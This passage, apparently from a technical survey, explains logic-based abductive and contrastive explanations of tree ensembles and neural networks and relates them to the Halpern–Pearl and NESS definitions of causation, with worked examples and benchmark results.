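Each check on a tree ensemble may take one MaxSAT call per rival class, so deletion on a model with 16 features and 10 classes needs up to 16 × 9 = 144 calls. Ignatiev and colleagues sped up these calls for boosted trees by saving the unsatisfiable cores the solver finds and recording which fixed features each depends on. In the iris model, fixing petal length at 1.4 rules out the soft constraint "not on the setosa path 'petal length < 2.45'". This remains true after the algorithm frees sepal length, so the solver does not have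 to prove it again. The solver can also stop before it reaches the exact optimum, because the check only has to determine whether a rival class can reach the predicted class's score.

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*, measured how long this approach takes for random forests whose trees cast weighted votes. They explained 200 decisions on each of about 30 public datasets, using forests with between 434 and 6,014 nodes. Computing one abductive explanation took less than 2 seconds on average for most datasets. The longest average was 28 seconds, for a dataset of handwritten digits with 16 features and 10 classes.

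The explanations varied in size more than their computing times would suggest. They contained 2.2 of the 4 features on average for the iris data and 14.8 of 57 for a spam filter. For a forest that classifies sonar signals, each explanation took only 3 seconds to compute, but they contained 32 of 60 features, while contrastive explanations for the same forest had 8 on average. A solver can therefore find a set quickly that is still too long for most people to use.

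Izza and colleagues mainly wanted to find the most general explanation of a decision. They replace each exact value with an interval, as described earlier, and look for the explanation that covers the largest share of all possible inputs. In one of their examples, a classifier predicts a high risk of disease for anyone aged at least 60 who weighs at least 80 kg. Ages run from 20 to 80 and weights from 50 to 150 kg. For a patient aged 65 who weighs 85 kg, the most general explanation is "aged 60 to 80 and weighing 80 to 150 kg". It covers a third of the age range and 70% of the weight range, or about 23% of all inputs.

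The search uses the hitting-set loop, with intervals in place of single features. One solver proposes the largest region that avoids all the counterexamples found so far, and another checks whether the model gives the same prediction throughout it. Coverage is a product of shares, but MaxSAT can only maximise sums, so the encoding weights each interval by the logarithm of its share. The worst-case number of rounds grows exponentially with both the number of features and the number of intervals per feature.

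Izza and colleagues tested the method on random forests with majority voting, using 25 decisions from each of 12 datasets and a limit of 15 minutes per decision. The table compares four of the datasets. The algorithm cannot widen the ordinary interval explanations any further, though a different choice of features or intervals might cover more.

| Dataset | Ordinary: coverage | Ordinary: time | Most general: coverage | Most general: rounds | Most general: time |
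|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 9.65% | 0.20 s | 9.85% | 8.1 | 0.63 s |
| banknote | 11.84% | 0.12 s | 24.11% | 8.3 | 20.98 s |
| appendicitis | 5.30% | 0.16 s | 18.44% | 62.7 | 97.23 s |
| wine | 1.51% | 0.27 s | 3.49% | 140.7 | 196.06 s |

Optimisation hardly improves the coverage for the iris data. It more than triples the coverage for the appendicitis data but takes about 600 times as long. The times for the most general explanations come from a mixed-integer programming solver, which finished all 300 decisions. A MaxSAT solver, using the better of two encodings for the hitting-set step, ran out of time on 34 of them, including 20 of the 25 wine decisions. The MaxSAT solver still checked the trees, a task that suits it better because it is mostly Boolean.

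The pattern was similar for boosted trees. An ordinary interval explanation took 0.07 to 6.9 seconds on average, depending on the dataset, and a most general one took 0.18 to 84 seconds.

### Are monotone or linear models necessary?

Kelly and Chockler, who work on causal explanations of image classifiers, have claimed that logical explanations of this kind are computable only for monotone or linear models. The checks do take very little computation for such models. If a classifier is monotone and its output is 1, the worst case for a set of fixed features is the input where all the free features have their lowest values. At (1,1,1), checking {1,2} only requires computing the output for (1,1,0), without a solver. In the worst case for a linear model, each free feature is at whichever end of its range lowers the predicted class's score most.

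But the sets can be computed even without fast checks. Random forests and boosted trees are generally neither monotone nor linear, since a tree can predict one class for medium values of a feature and another for both low and high values. Izza and colleagues nevertheless computed exact explanations for forests with thousands of nodes, usually within seconds. The claim is therefore too strong as a statement about what is computable.

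Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva presented the first experiments on abductive explanations of neural networks in 2019. Marques-Silva wrote in 2026 that there had been "no observable improvements since then" for explanations whose guarantee covers all possible inputs. For large neural networks, researchers have instead turned to distance-restricted explanations, which guarantee the output only for inputs close to the original.

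### FAME and larger neural networks

FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, computes distance-restricted explanations of image classifiers. An exact solver would have to consider how each neuron behaves at every allowed input. FAME instead uses upper bounds that are quick to compute but may be too pessimistic. For each rival class i, it bounds how far that class's score can rise above the score of the predicted class c:

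score of i − score of c ≤ bᵢ + (the sum of cᵢⱼ over all freed pixels j)

Here bᵢ is the bound when every pixel has its actual value, and cᵢⱼ is the most that pixel j can add to it by varying within the permitted distance. If the right-hand side is at most 0 for every rival class, FAME can free the whole batch at once.

In one of the paper's examples, b is −10 for class 1 and −20 for class 2, so the freed pixels can add at most 10 and 20 respectively.

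| Pixel | Added for class 1 | Added for class 2 | Largest share of a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| B | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| C | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME first frees C, the pixel with the lowest figure in the last column, and then A. Freeing B as well would bring the total for class 1 to 12, above the limit of 10, so B stays fixed. FAME then recomputes the bounds on the smaller set of inputs still under consideration. The new bounds are often tighter, which allows FAME to free more pixels.

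If the bounds are too loose to show that a pixel is unnecessary, FAME keeps it. The resulting set is sufficient but may not be minimal, and making it minimal requires an exact solver. The batches don't depend on the order of the features, but a final step still tests the remaining pixels one at a time in some order. Boumazouza and colleagues nonetheless present the method as independent of feature order.

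They compared FAME with VERIX+ on networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB). Each pixel value could change by at most 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for the signs. The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time.

| Network | VERIX+ | FAME | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
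| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

FAME alone was faster on all four networks, by a factor of 25 on the last. The paper describes FAME's explanations as consistently smaller than those of VERIX+, but they were larger on the fully connected network for traffic signs. The first and last columns both report subset-minimal sets, so the difference between 280 and 224 features for the first network shows how much the size of such a set can depend on how an algorithm finds it. These networks are small. The fully connected one for digits has two hidden layers of ten neurons each, and its explanations still contain more than a quarter of the 784 pixels.

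The largest network in the paper is ResNet-2B, which has five convolutional layers and classifies colour photographs of 1,024 pixels. Each colour value could change by at most 2/255, or two brightness steps. The exact method ran out of time or memory on this network. A single round of FAME freed between 5 and 6 pixels on average, while repeated rounds freed 476 and took about 32 minutes per image. Boumazouza and colleagues report that the complete procedure freed an average of 241 pixels, which is puzzling because the step it adds to the repeated rounds can only free more. By the last two figures, the explanations contained between 53% and 76% of the image. Without an exact solver, nobody can tell how many of those pixels are necessary for the guarantee.

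## Reading a minimal set as a claim about causes among the inputs

When a solver returns {3} for the three-feature classifier at (1,1,1), it has proved that x3 = 1 guarantees the output 1. Yet x3 = 1 fails the but-for test, because the output stays at 1 when only x3 changes. It may still count as a cause under another definition, and the most influential formal definition comes from Halpern and Pearl.

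### The Halpern–Pearl definition

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplified a definition that Halpern and Pearl had published in two versions, in 2001 and 2005. All three versions use structural causal models. Factors outside the model determine the exogenous variables in these models, and each endogenous variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. A context assigns values to the exogenous variables. If the equations contain no loops, the context determines the value of every variable. An intervention that sets X to x replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged.

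Let X be a set of variables, x their values and φ an outcome. In the modified version, X = x is an actual cause of φ in a given context if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and φ both hold in that context.
- AC2: For some set W of variables and some alternative values x′, φ would not hold if someone set X to x′ while keeping every variable in W at its actual value.
- AC3: No proper subset of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

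When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test applied to a set of facts. A non-empty W matters in cases of preemption, where one process cuts off another that would have had the same result. These cases require a model with intermediate steps. AC3 excludes unnecessary facts from a cause, so if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping it and sneezing does not count as another cause. Halpern calls each member of a cause "part of a cause". He writes that the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful, and he does not claim to have proved that his is correct.

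In *Actual Causality*, Halpern applies his definition of a cause to two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. If the forest burns down only when both drop a match, each match is a cause by itself. If either match is enough, changing one makes no difference, and only the two matches together are a cause. People would normally still call each match a cause, and Halpern suggests that what we call a cause in everyday language is typically part of a cause under his definition.

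### Contrastive explanations are the actual causes

A classifier κ with m features becomes a structural causal model with one endogenous variable per feature, X1 to Xm, and an output variable O. Each Xi copies its value from its own exogenous variable, so no feature influences another. The output equation is O = κ(X1, …, Xm). The context is the actual input v, at which O = c.

In this model, the sets of features that are actual causes of O = c are exactly the contrastive explanations. The proof takes the three conditions in turn, for a set S of features with their actual values:

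1. AC1 always holds, because the features have their actual values and the output is c.
2. In AC2, W cannot contain O, because keeping the output at c would rule out any change in it. W can therefore contain only features. Those outside S keep their actual values anyway, since changing S does not affect them, so it makes no difference whether W includes them. What remains of AC2 is that for some input x, xi = vi for all i outside S and κ(x) ≠ c. This is the earlier definition of a set that can change the output.
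3. AC3 then requires that no smaller set inside S can change the output, as the definition of a contrastive explanation also does.

The second step fails if changing one feature would change another, or if other variables lie between the features and the output.

At (1,1,1) the output of the three-feature classifier is overdetermined, because x3 = 1 guarantees it and so do x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 together. Changing any single feature leaves the output the same, so there is no but-for cause. The contrastive explanations are again {1,3} and {2,3}, so the actual causes are "x1 = 1 and x3 = 1" and "x2 = 1 and x3 = 1".

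With x2 = 1, the output needs at least one of x1 = 1 or x3 = 1. The word "and" can wrongly suggest that it needs both, but x3 = 1 is enough by itself. Halpern likewise says of the arsonists that the but-for cause of the fire is that one or the other dropped a match.

The abductive explanations at (1,1,1) are {3} and {1,2}. Neither is an actual cause, because the output stays at 1 if x3 changes alone or if x1 and x2 change together. So the MUS that a solver returns to explain an output may not be a cause under this definition.

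Sometimes the same set of inputs is both an abductive explanation and an actual cause. In one of Halpern's examples, candidate B wins an election 11–0. Any six votes guarantee the victory, and changing any six reverses it, so the 462 sets of six votes are both the abductive explanations and the actual causes. If B wins 6–5 instead, the six votes for B form the only abductive explanation, but each of them is a cause by itself.

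### Parts of causes

An abductive explanation need not be a cause, but each of its members is part of one. This follows from the hitting-set duality that Ignatiev and colleagues proved. If feature i belongs to an abductive explanation A, then A without i would miss at least one contrastive explanation, because A is a minimal hitting set of them, and that one must contain i. The same argument with the two kinds of explanation swapped gives the converse. A feature is therefore part of an actual cause if and only if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation.

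In the admissions example, the student with four favourable features had three abductive explanations. Their minimal hitting sets are five pairs of features, and each pair is an actual cause of her admission. The sixth pair, first application and exam, is not a cause, because her work experience and grades would still guarantee admission if she lost those two features.

An analyst with only one abductive explanation cannot conclude that the other features played no part. At (1,1,1) the solver may return {3}, although x1 and x2 are also parts of causes. Similarly, a lender can keep an applicant's age out of the reported set by testing age first, but age may still be part of a cause of the decision. To rule this out, the lender would have to show that age belongs to no abductive explanation.

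Parts of causes can also differ in importance. Halpern and Hana Chockler define a degree of responsibility to measure this. In this model, a feature's responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest contrastive explanation that contains it. Each voter for B has responsibility 1/6 if the vote is 11–0 and 1 if it is 6–5. At (0,0,0), where the contrastive explanations are {3} and {1,2}, x3 has responsibility 1 and the other two features have 1/2. A MaxSAT solver with equal weights finds a smallest contrastive explanation, so the features it returns have the highest responsibility. If the weights are unequal and only express an analyst's preferences, the solver's answer does not have this causal meaning.

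### What an abductive explanation claims about interventions

A contrastive explanation claims that some intervention on its features would change the output. An abductive explanation S makes a claim about every intervention on the other features:

for all values y of the features outside S: setting S to its actual values and the others to y gives O = c.

Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, defines when some facts are sufficient for an outcome in a structural causal model. He shows that they are sufficient exactly when the outcome holds under every intervention on all the remaining variables. In the classifier's model, this is the condition above.

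Halpern also has a definition of explanation, separate from that of a cause, which Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, restate. It depends on a set K of contexts, which can represent the situations that someone considers possible. For a set S of features with given values, the conditions for explaining O = c are:

- EX1a: In every context in K where S has these values and O = c, at least one member of S is part of an actual cause of O = c.
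- EX1b: Setting S to these values gives O = c in every context in K.
- EX2: No proper subset of S satisfies EX1a and EX1b.
- EX3: In at least one context in K, S has these values and O = c.

Let K contain every possible input. EX1b then requires S to be sufficient for the output, and the actual input satisfies EX3. EX1a follows from EX1b because, at any input w where S has the given values, S still guarantees the output, so deleting unneeded members of S leaves an abductive explanation of the output at w. Unless the classifier gives the same output for every input, this explanation is not empty, and by the duality each of its members is part of a cause at w. The only remaining condition is minimality, so Halpern's explanations over all inputs are exactly the abductive explanations.

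### Starting from a masked image

Kelly and Chockler reach the same equivalence for image classifiers, along with other equivalences that depend on the starting point. Their model has a variable for each pixel, which is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is masked. The output is 1 if the classifier gives the partly masked image the same class as the original. They define three kinds of minimal sets.

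| Kind of set | Starting point | What the set must do |
|---|---|---|
| single-context sufficient | fully masked image | give the original class when its pixels become visible |
| multi-context sufficient | every context in a chosen collection | give the original class when its pixels become visible |
| necessary | original image | change the class when a mask hides its pixels |

By one lemma, the multi-context sufficient sets over all possible contexts are the same as the abductive explanations. This holds if the contexts include every combination of values the pixels can take. If they include only images with some pixels blacked out, the guarantee covers only those images.

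Another lemma equates contrastive explanations with single-context sufficient sets, and both with actual causes. This holds only if the outcome being explained is the output for the fully masked image. That output is normally 0, and revealing a minimal set of pixels changes it to 1, so hiding those pixels is an actual cause of the 0. Finding the causes of the original classification requires starting from the visible image, where they correspond to the necessary sets. The paper's proof takes AC1 from the visible image, where the output is 1, but matches AC2 to a condition on the masked image.

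In the three-feature classifier, if 0 is the masking value, fully masking (1,1,1) gives (0,0,0). Revealing x3 alone restores the output 1, and so does revealing x1 and x2 together, so the single-context sufficient sets are {3} and {1,2}. These are the contrastive explanations at (0,0,0). The causes of the output at (1,1,1) are the necessary sets, {1,3} and {2,3}. Someone who applied the lemma to the original input would wrongly name x3 = 1 as a cause by itself.

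At (1,1,1), the single-context sufficient sets happen to be the abductive explanations, because revealing more features never returns this classifier's output to 0. Image classifiers don't have this property. Kelly and Chockler give an example in which a network classifies a photograph as a ladybug and assigns the same class to a few of its pixels alone. Adding a few more pixels from the photograph changes the class to a newt.

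A classifier that outputs 1 if x1 = 1 and either x2 = 0 or x3 = 1 behaves the same way. Its output at (1,1,1) is 1. Revealing x1 alone gives (1,0,0), with output 1, but revealing x2 as well gives (1,1,0), with output 0. The only single-context sufficient set is {1}, whereas the only abductive explanation is {1,3}. This contradicts another lemma, that every multi-context sufficient set lies inside a single-context one whenever the fully masked image is among the contexts. The inclusion should be reversed. The example also shows that the duality does not extend to single-context sets, since {1} shares no member with the necessary set {3}. Kelly and Chockler note that this can happen.

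Their tool, ReX, found sufficient sets that averaged about 4% of the image across three networks and three datasets. FAME's explanations of colour photographs, described earlier, contained more than half of the image. These results come from different models and images, and the sets also mean different things. A ReX set shows how the network classifies those pixels against one masked background, while a FAME set guarantees the class for every image within a small distance of the original.

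### The but-for, Halpern–Pearl and NESS tests

Lawyers have a test for cases in which the but-for test fails, called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described it, and Richard Wright later developed and named it. A fact is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual facts that is sufficient for the outcome but would not be sufficient without that fact. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) objects that the test does not define "sufficient". For a classifier, "sufficient" can mean that the set guarantees the output for every value of the other features.

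Under this definition, a feature passes the NESS test if and only if it belongs to an abductive explanation. Suppose a set guarantees the output but would not do so without feature i. Deleting unneeded features one at a time reduces the set to an abductive explanation, which must contain i, because otherwise the set without i would also guarantee the output. Conversely, an abductive explanation is minimal, so removing any of its features leaves a set that does not guarantee the output.

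The table compares the tests at three inputs to the three-feature classifier. The two older versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition share a row because they give the same results at these inputs.

| Test | (1,1,1), output 1 | (0,0,0), output 0 | (1,0,0), output 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | no cause | x3 | x2; x3 |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | x1 with x3; x2 with x3 | x3; x1 with x2 | x2; x3 |
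| Older Halpern–Pearl | x1; x2; x3 | x1; x2; x3 | x2; x3 |
| NESS | x1; x2; x3 | x1; x2; x3 | x2; x3 |

The older versions allow W to take values other than its actual ones, subject to further conditions. At (1,1,1), we may therefore suppose that x3 is 0, in which case the output depends on x1. Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2002), in *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach*, apply an older version to the arsonists example and find that each match alone is an actual cause of the fire, but the two together are not. Halpern proved that every part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both older ones.

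All the tests in the table except the but-for test identify the same features as relevant, but they differ on whether the cause is a single feature or a group. The groups in the modified definition also show which features would have to change together to alter the output. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) gives conditions that guarantee that a version of the NESS test and the definition Halpern and Pearl had at the time give the same results. In models with intermediate steps, the tests can differ on which events are causes at all.

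### Counterfactual explanations that guarantee the change

A contrastive explanation shows only that some new values of its features would change the output if the other features stayed the same. It does not specify which values. For example, the small ReLU network described earlier has three features, each ranging from 0 to 4, and predicts class 1 at (1,1,3), where {1,2} is a contrastive explanation. Changing x1 to 0 and x2 to 4 gives class 2, but changing both to 4 does not. The first change also fails to give class 2 if x3 rises from 3 to 4 at the same time.

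The missing values also matter for understanding the decision. Miller (2018) argues in *Contrastive Explanation* that an answer to "Why P rather than Q?" should give the difference between the two cases. If someone asks why a classifier labelled a bird as a crow and not a magpie, the answer should mention the magpie's white colouring, not the beak, which both birds have. A set of feature names identifies which features differ but not how they differ.

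Ignatiev and colleagues, in the 2026 paper that the three-feature classifier comes from, propose conjunctive counterfactual explanations, which guarantee the change. Each has three parts:

- the features to change, γ
- an input y, called the witness, which gives their new values and matches the original input v on all other features
- the support, δ, which lists the features that must keep their original values

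The remaining features are free. The condition is

for every input x: if xi = yi for all i in γ and xi = vi for all i in δ, then κ(x) ≠ c,

and γ must be subset-minimal. At (1,0,0), where the output is 0, one such explanation changes x2 to 1 and has x1 in its support. The output is then 1 whatever the value of x3. Another changes x3 to 1 and needs no support. The two contrastive explanations, {2} and {3}, look alike, but the change to x2 works only while x1 = 1.

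Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the sets γ are exactly the contrastive explanations, and therefore the actual causes in the model above. They add the new values and the support. To compute these, they first find a contrastive explanation and its witness y, then an abductive explanation of the new output at y. The support consists of the features in the abductive explanation that are not in the contrastive one.

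The method works because every set that guarantees the new output at y must contain all of γ. If such a set omitted a feature in γ, restoring that feature's original value would preserve the new output. A smaller set of changes would then alter the original output, so γ would not be minimal. The second search can therefore fix γ from the start and test only the other features. At (1,0,0), changing x2 gives the witness (1,1,0), whose only abductive explanation is {1,2}. Removing feature 2 leaves the support {1}.

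The paper also connects these explanations to an older theory of counterfactuals by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, in which "if A were true, B would be true" holds if B is true in all the closest possible worlds where A is true. Xinghan Liu and Emiliano Lorini apply this to classifiers by treating inputs as worlds and measuring distance by the number of features on which two inputs differ. The closest inputs to (1,0,0) with a different output are (1,1,0) and (1,0,1), which gives the counterfactual "if x2 or x3 were 1, the output would be 1".

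A closest-world explanation must include all the closest inputs with a different output, whereas a conjunctive explanation needs only one witness. But the closest-world explanation leaves out causes that require more changes to the input. At (0,0,0), the closest input with output 1 is (0,0,1), so the closest-world explanation includes only x3, although x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 together are also an actual cause.

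Ignatiev and colleagues tested their method on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets. They used a MaxSAT solver for boosted trees and a mixed-integer programming solver for small neural networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons. The method finished on every prediction.

| Conjunctive counterfactual explanations | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Features to change, mean (median) | 2.0 (1) | 2.1 (1) |
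| Features in the support, mean (median) | 8.2 (7) | 20.6 (17) |
| Free features, mean share | 58.3% | 17.4% |
| Explanations that cover only the witness | 0.2% | 21.8% |
| Time, mean (median) | 2.1 s (0.5 s) | 0.3 s (0.1 s) |

The median number of features that must change is one, so at least half of the predictions have a but-for cause, and overdetermination like that at (1,1,1) affects at most half of them. This count allows a feature to take any value in its range, even one that is implausible given the rest of the input. The guarantee was much weaker for the neural networks, where more than a fifth of the explanations covered only a single input. Choosing a witness further from the boundary between classes reduced this share to 11.8%.

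Listing the closest worlds was much slower. It was possible only for the trees, because their thresholds divide the inputs into finitely many regions. Of the 3,755 runs, 428 did not finish within five minutes. Among the runs that finished, the median number of closest worlds was 19 and the maximum was 17,697.

The paper also compares its method with three established tools that return a single input with a different output. One of them, DiCE, was faster on the trees, averaging 0.5 seconds, and changed 2.3 features on average. Ignatiev and colleagues then computed an abductive explanation for each input that DiCE returned. For 22.6% of the tree predictions and 9.2% of the network predictions, this explanation omitted at least one feature that DiCE had changed. By the argument above, DiCE had changed more features than necessary in those cases.

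### Entailment and causation

Pearl and Wright disagree about how to define causation, but both deny that logical sufficiency is enough for it. Pearl wrote, as quoted by Beckers, that "the language of logical necessity and sufficiency is inadequate" for expressing the intuition behind the NESS test. Wright distinguishes lawful sufficiency, where the outcome follows by a chain of logical implications, from causal sufficiency, where it follows from causal laws, which run from the conditions to their result.

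The objection applies to minimal unsatisfiable subsets (MUSes) in general. The three-feature classifier outputs 1 at (1,1,0), and this output and x3 = 0 together entail x1 = 1. If an analyst made those two facts soft constraints and added the false claim x1 = 0 as a hard constraint, the solver would return both facts as an MUS, just as it does for an abductive explanation. But overwriting the output with 1 would not change x1, so the MUS does not describe a cause of x1 = 1.

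Abductive explanations avoid this problem because their soft constraints concern only inputs and the negated fact concerns the output. Someone could give the model any combination of input values that the solver considers, so "for every input" in the logical definition covers the same cases as "under every intervention on the other inputs". The causal direction comes from the model's computation, and the solver's proof establishes only that there are no exceptions.

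The causal law is also less doubtful for a model than it usually is in science or in court. Wright describes causal laws as empirically derived, but O = κ(X1, …, Xm) is the computation the model performs. The constraints could still fail to match the model in use, and running the model on the solver's counterexamples would reveal some of these mismatches.

The reply supports the claim that fixing x1 and x2 at 1 guarantees the output, whatever anyone does to x3. It does not make {1,2} an actual cause under the modified definition, and it does not cover interventions that the constraints exclude. For example, if an analyst adds the hard constraint that x3 = 1 whenever x1 = 1, then x1 = 1 alone becomes sufficient for the output. But someone who could set x1 to 1 and both x2 and x3 to 0 would still get the output 0.

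## Choosing the range of inputs, and how correlation enters

A sufficient set guarantees the output only for the inputs that the hard constraints allow. In most of the examples so far, these were all the combinations of feature values. Analysts often exclude some combinations because they cannot occur, do not resemble the data or lie too far from the original input. The inputs that remain form the input domain, D, which must include the original input v. A set S is sufficient over D if

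for every input x in D: if xi = vi for all i in S, then κ(x) = c,

and it can change the output over D if

for some input x in D: xi = vi for all i outside S, and κ(x) ≠ c.

The hitting-set duality holds for every such domain. But removing inputs from D removes possible counterexamples, so more sets become sufficient and fewer can change the output. As the domain shrinks, abductive explanations therefore tend to get shorter and contrastive explanations longer.

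| Input domain | What a sufficient set guarantees |
|---|---|
| all combinations of feature values | the output stays the same whatever anyone does to the other features |
| inputs close to the original | the output stays the same if the other features change only slightly |
| inputs that satisfy known rules | the output stays the same as long as the rules hold |
| inputs that resemble the data | the output stays the same for inputs that a detector accepts as realistic |
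| one masked background | the output is the same for one input, in which every other feature has the masking value |
| a finite sample | no input in the sample has these values and a different output |

### A feature that the model never reads

Suppose a model has three yes-or-no features and outputs the value of x3. At (1,0,1) it outputs 1, and {3} is the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive one. An analyst then adds the hard constraint x1 = x3, perhaps because the two features agree in every record. Negating the prediction means the output is 0, so x3 must be 0, and by the new constraint x1 must be 0 too. This contradicts the soft constraint x1 = 1, so {1} is now an abductive explanation, as is {3}. The only contrastive explanation is now {1,3}, because the two features have to change together.

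But changing x1 alone gives (0,0,1), and the output is still 1. The solver's result is correct, because x1 = 1 guarantees the output for every input with x1 = x3. Its proof first derives x3 = 1 from x1 = 1 using the added constraint, which is not part of what the model computes, and then derives the output from x3 using the model's formula.

Whether x1 is a cause in the world depends on why the two features agree. Suppose the model opens a bedroom window when the room is warm (x3 = 1). The table lists three possible meanings of x1.

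| x1 = 1 means | Why x1 = x3 | Effect of intervening on x1 |
|---|---|---|
| the bedroom heater is on | the heater warms the room, so x1 produces x3 | switching it off cools the room, and the model closes the window |
| the thermometer reads "warm" | the room's warmth determines the reading, so x3 produces x1 | tampering with the reading leaves the window open |
| the hall is warm | one boiler heats both rooms, so x1 and x3 share a cause | cooling only the hall leaves the window open |

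The constraint and the minimal sets are the same in all three cases. The equality still holds after an intervention on the heater, but not after one on the thermometer or the hall. A structural causal model would distinguish the cases by giving each variable its own equation, whereas a hard constraint only specifies which combinations are allowed. Even the heater affects the output only through the room's temperature, so editing the recorded value of x1 without measuring x3 again would not change the output.

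This kind of error cannot occur if resetting feature i to its actual value in any input in D gives an input that is also in D. Under this condition, if feature i never affects the model's output, it cannot belong to an abductive explanation. To see why, let S be a sufficient set that contains i, and let x be any input in D that matches v on the rest of S. Resetting feature i in x gives an input in D that matches v on all of S, so its output is c. The reset does not change the output, so x also has output c, and S is sufficient without i.

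The full feature space meets this condition. The constraint x1 = x3 does not, because resetting x1 to 1 in (0,0,0) gives (1,0,0), which the constraint excludes. Correlation enters a minimal set through such exclusions, because they make the value of one feature informative about another within D.

A constraint can also remove a real cause from an explanation. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, describe a model that outputs whether an odd number of its three features are 1. At (1,1,1), changing any one feature changes the output, so all three are but-for causes. With the constraint x1 = x2, the first two features must change together and their effects cancel, so the only explanation of either kind is {3}.

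In another of their examples, the output is 1 if at least two of three features are 1. At (1,1,0), the output is 1 even though x3 = 0 counts against it. If a rule requires x1 and x2 to both be 1 whenever x3 is 0, then x3 = 0 alone guarantees the output 1. The solver can therefore give x3 = 0 as the explanation, although it is the only feature value that counts against the output.

### Small neighbourhoods

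FAME computes distance-restricted explanations, which consider only inputs within a chosen distance of the original. This set of inputs meets the reset condition, because restoring a feature's original value brings an input closer to the original. A feature the model does not use therefore cannot enter the explanation, but the guarantee holds only within the chosen distance.

Marques-Silva notes that these explanations are closely related to adversarial robustness. An adversarial example is an input close to the original that receives a different output. If none exists within the chosen distance, the model is robust there, and the empty set is sufficient. Otherwise, the contrastive explanations are the minimal sets of features that an adversarial example can alter, and an abductive explanation must contain at least one feature from each. A candidate set is sufficient if the model is robust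 when those features are fixed, so tools that verify robustness can also compute explanations.

The small ReLU network from earlier, which predicts class 1 at (1,1,3), shows how the distance affects the result. Each feature ranges from 0 to 4.

| Largest change to any feature | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the empty set | none |
| 1.5 | {1}; {2}; {3} | {1,2,3} |
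| no limit within the range | {1,2}; {1,3}; {2,3} | {1,2}; {1,3}; {2,3} |

If changes are limited to 1.5, an adversarial example has to alter all three features, as (0, 2.5, 1.5) does, so holding any one of them fixed is enough to preserve the prediction. This guarantee fails for larger changes. For example, the network predicts class 2 if x1 stays at 1 while x2 rises to 4 and x3 falls to 0. Changing {1,2,3} can still change the output without the limit, but so can changing smaller sets.

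### A fixed masking value

Kelly and Chockler's single-context sufficient sets depend on the masking value. For the three-feature classifier at (1,1,1), masking with 0 gave {3} and {1,2}. Masking every feature with 1 leaves the input unchanged, so the empty set is sufficient. The definition allows other choices, including a second image as the background, but their experiments always used 0.

In the ladybug example, only 10 or 20 extra pixels (the paper gives both figures) changed the predicted class to newt. The sufficient set therefore does not guarantee the class even for partly masked versions of one photograph.

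Kelly and Chockler also compared the sizes of sufficient sets. ReX, LIME and Grad-CAM (which uses a network's hidden layers) each ranked the pixels by importance. An algorithm then revealed the pixels in that order until the model again predicted the original class.

| Ranking method | Network | Average size in pixels | Share of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | average of three | 2,173 | 4% |
| LIME | average of three | 7,037 | 14% |
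| Grad-CAM | ResNet50 | 2,561 | 5% |
| Grad-CAM | Swin_t | 30,465 | 61% |

This procedure is greedy, so the sets may contain unnecessary pixels, and their size depends on the quality of the ranking as well as the network's behaviour. Of the three networks, ResNet50 generally needed the fewest pixels and MobileNet needed far more than the other two.

The small sets often preserve little beyond the predicted class. For a photograph of a washbasin, the network's confidence was 0.6 on the whole image but only 0.04 on the sufficient set. Kelly and Chockler therefore also looked for sets that restore the original confidence and change the class when removed. These took up 53% of the image on average with ReX, 54% with LIME and 59% with Grad-CAM, so the methods differed much less by this stricter standard.

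A minimal masked set cannot contain an unread pixel either, because masking that pixel does not change the output. But the masked images are unlike any photograph the networks were trained on. Some researchers object to all explanations that rely on such images and have proposed restricting the domain to realistic inputs.

### Inputs that satisfy known rules

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, give the example of two drugs that doctors never prescribe together. If a model's decision follows from "drug A and not drug B", they prefer the explanation "drug A" because they consider "not drug B" redundant. They treat a classifier as undefined on inputs that violate such constraints, so these inputs cannot be counterexamples to an explanation. They also prove that every explanation that ignores the constraints contains one that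 takes them into account.

The explanation "drug A" is shorter, but the model may still depend on drug B. If a doctor did prescribe both, drug A might no longer guarantee the decision, and only the longer explanation would show this.

Gorji and Rubin require that explanations not depend on the classifier's outputs for excluded inputs. This greatly limits the causal claims the explanations can support. If only inputs with x1 = x3 are allowed, a model that outputs x1 and one that outputs x3 agree on every allowed input. They must therefore receive the same explanations, and nobody could tell from these which feature a model reads. Gorji and Rubin also treat two explanations as equivalent if they cover the same allowed inputs, and report one of them arbitrarily. Under the same constraint, an analyst could therefore report x1 = 1 in place of x3 = 1.

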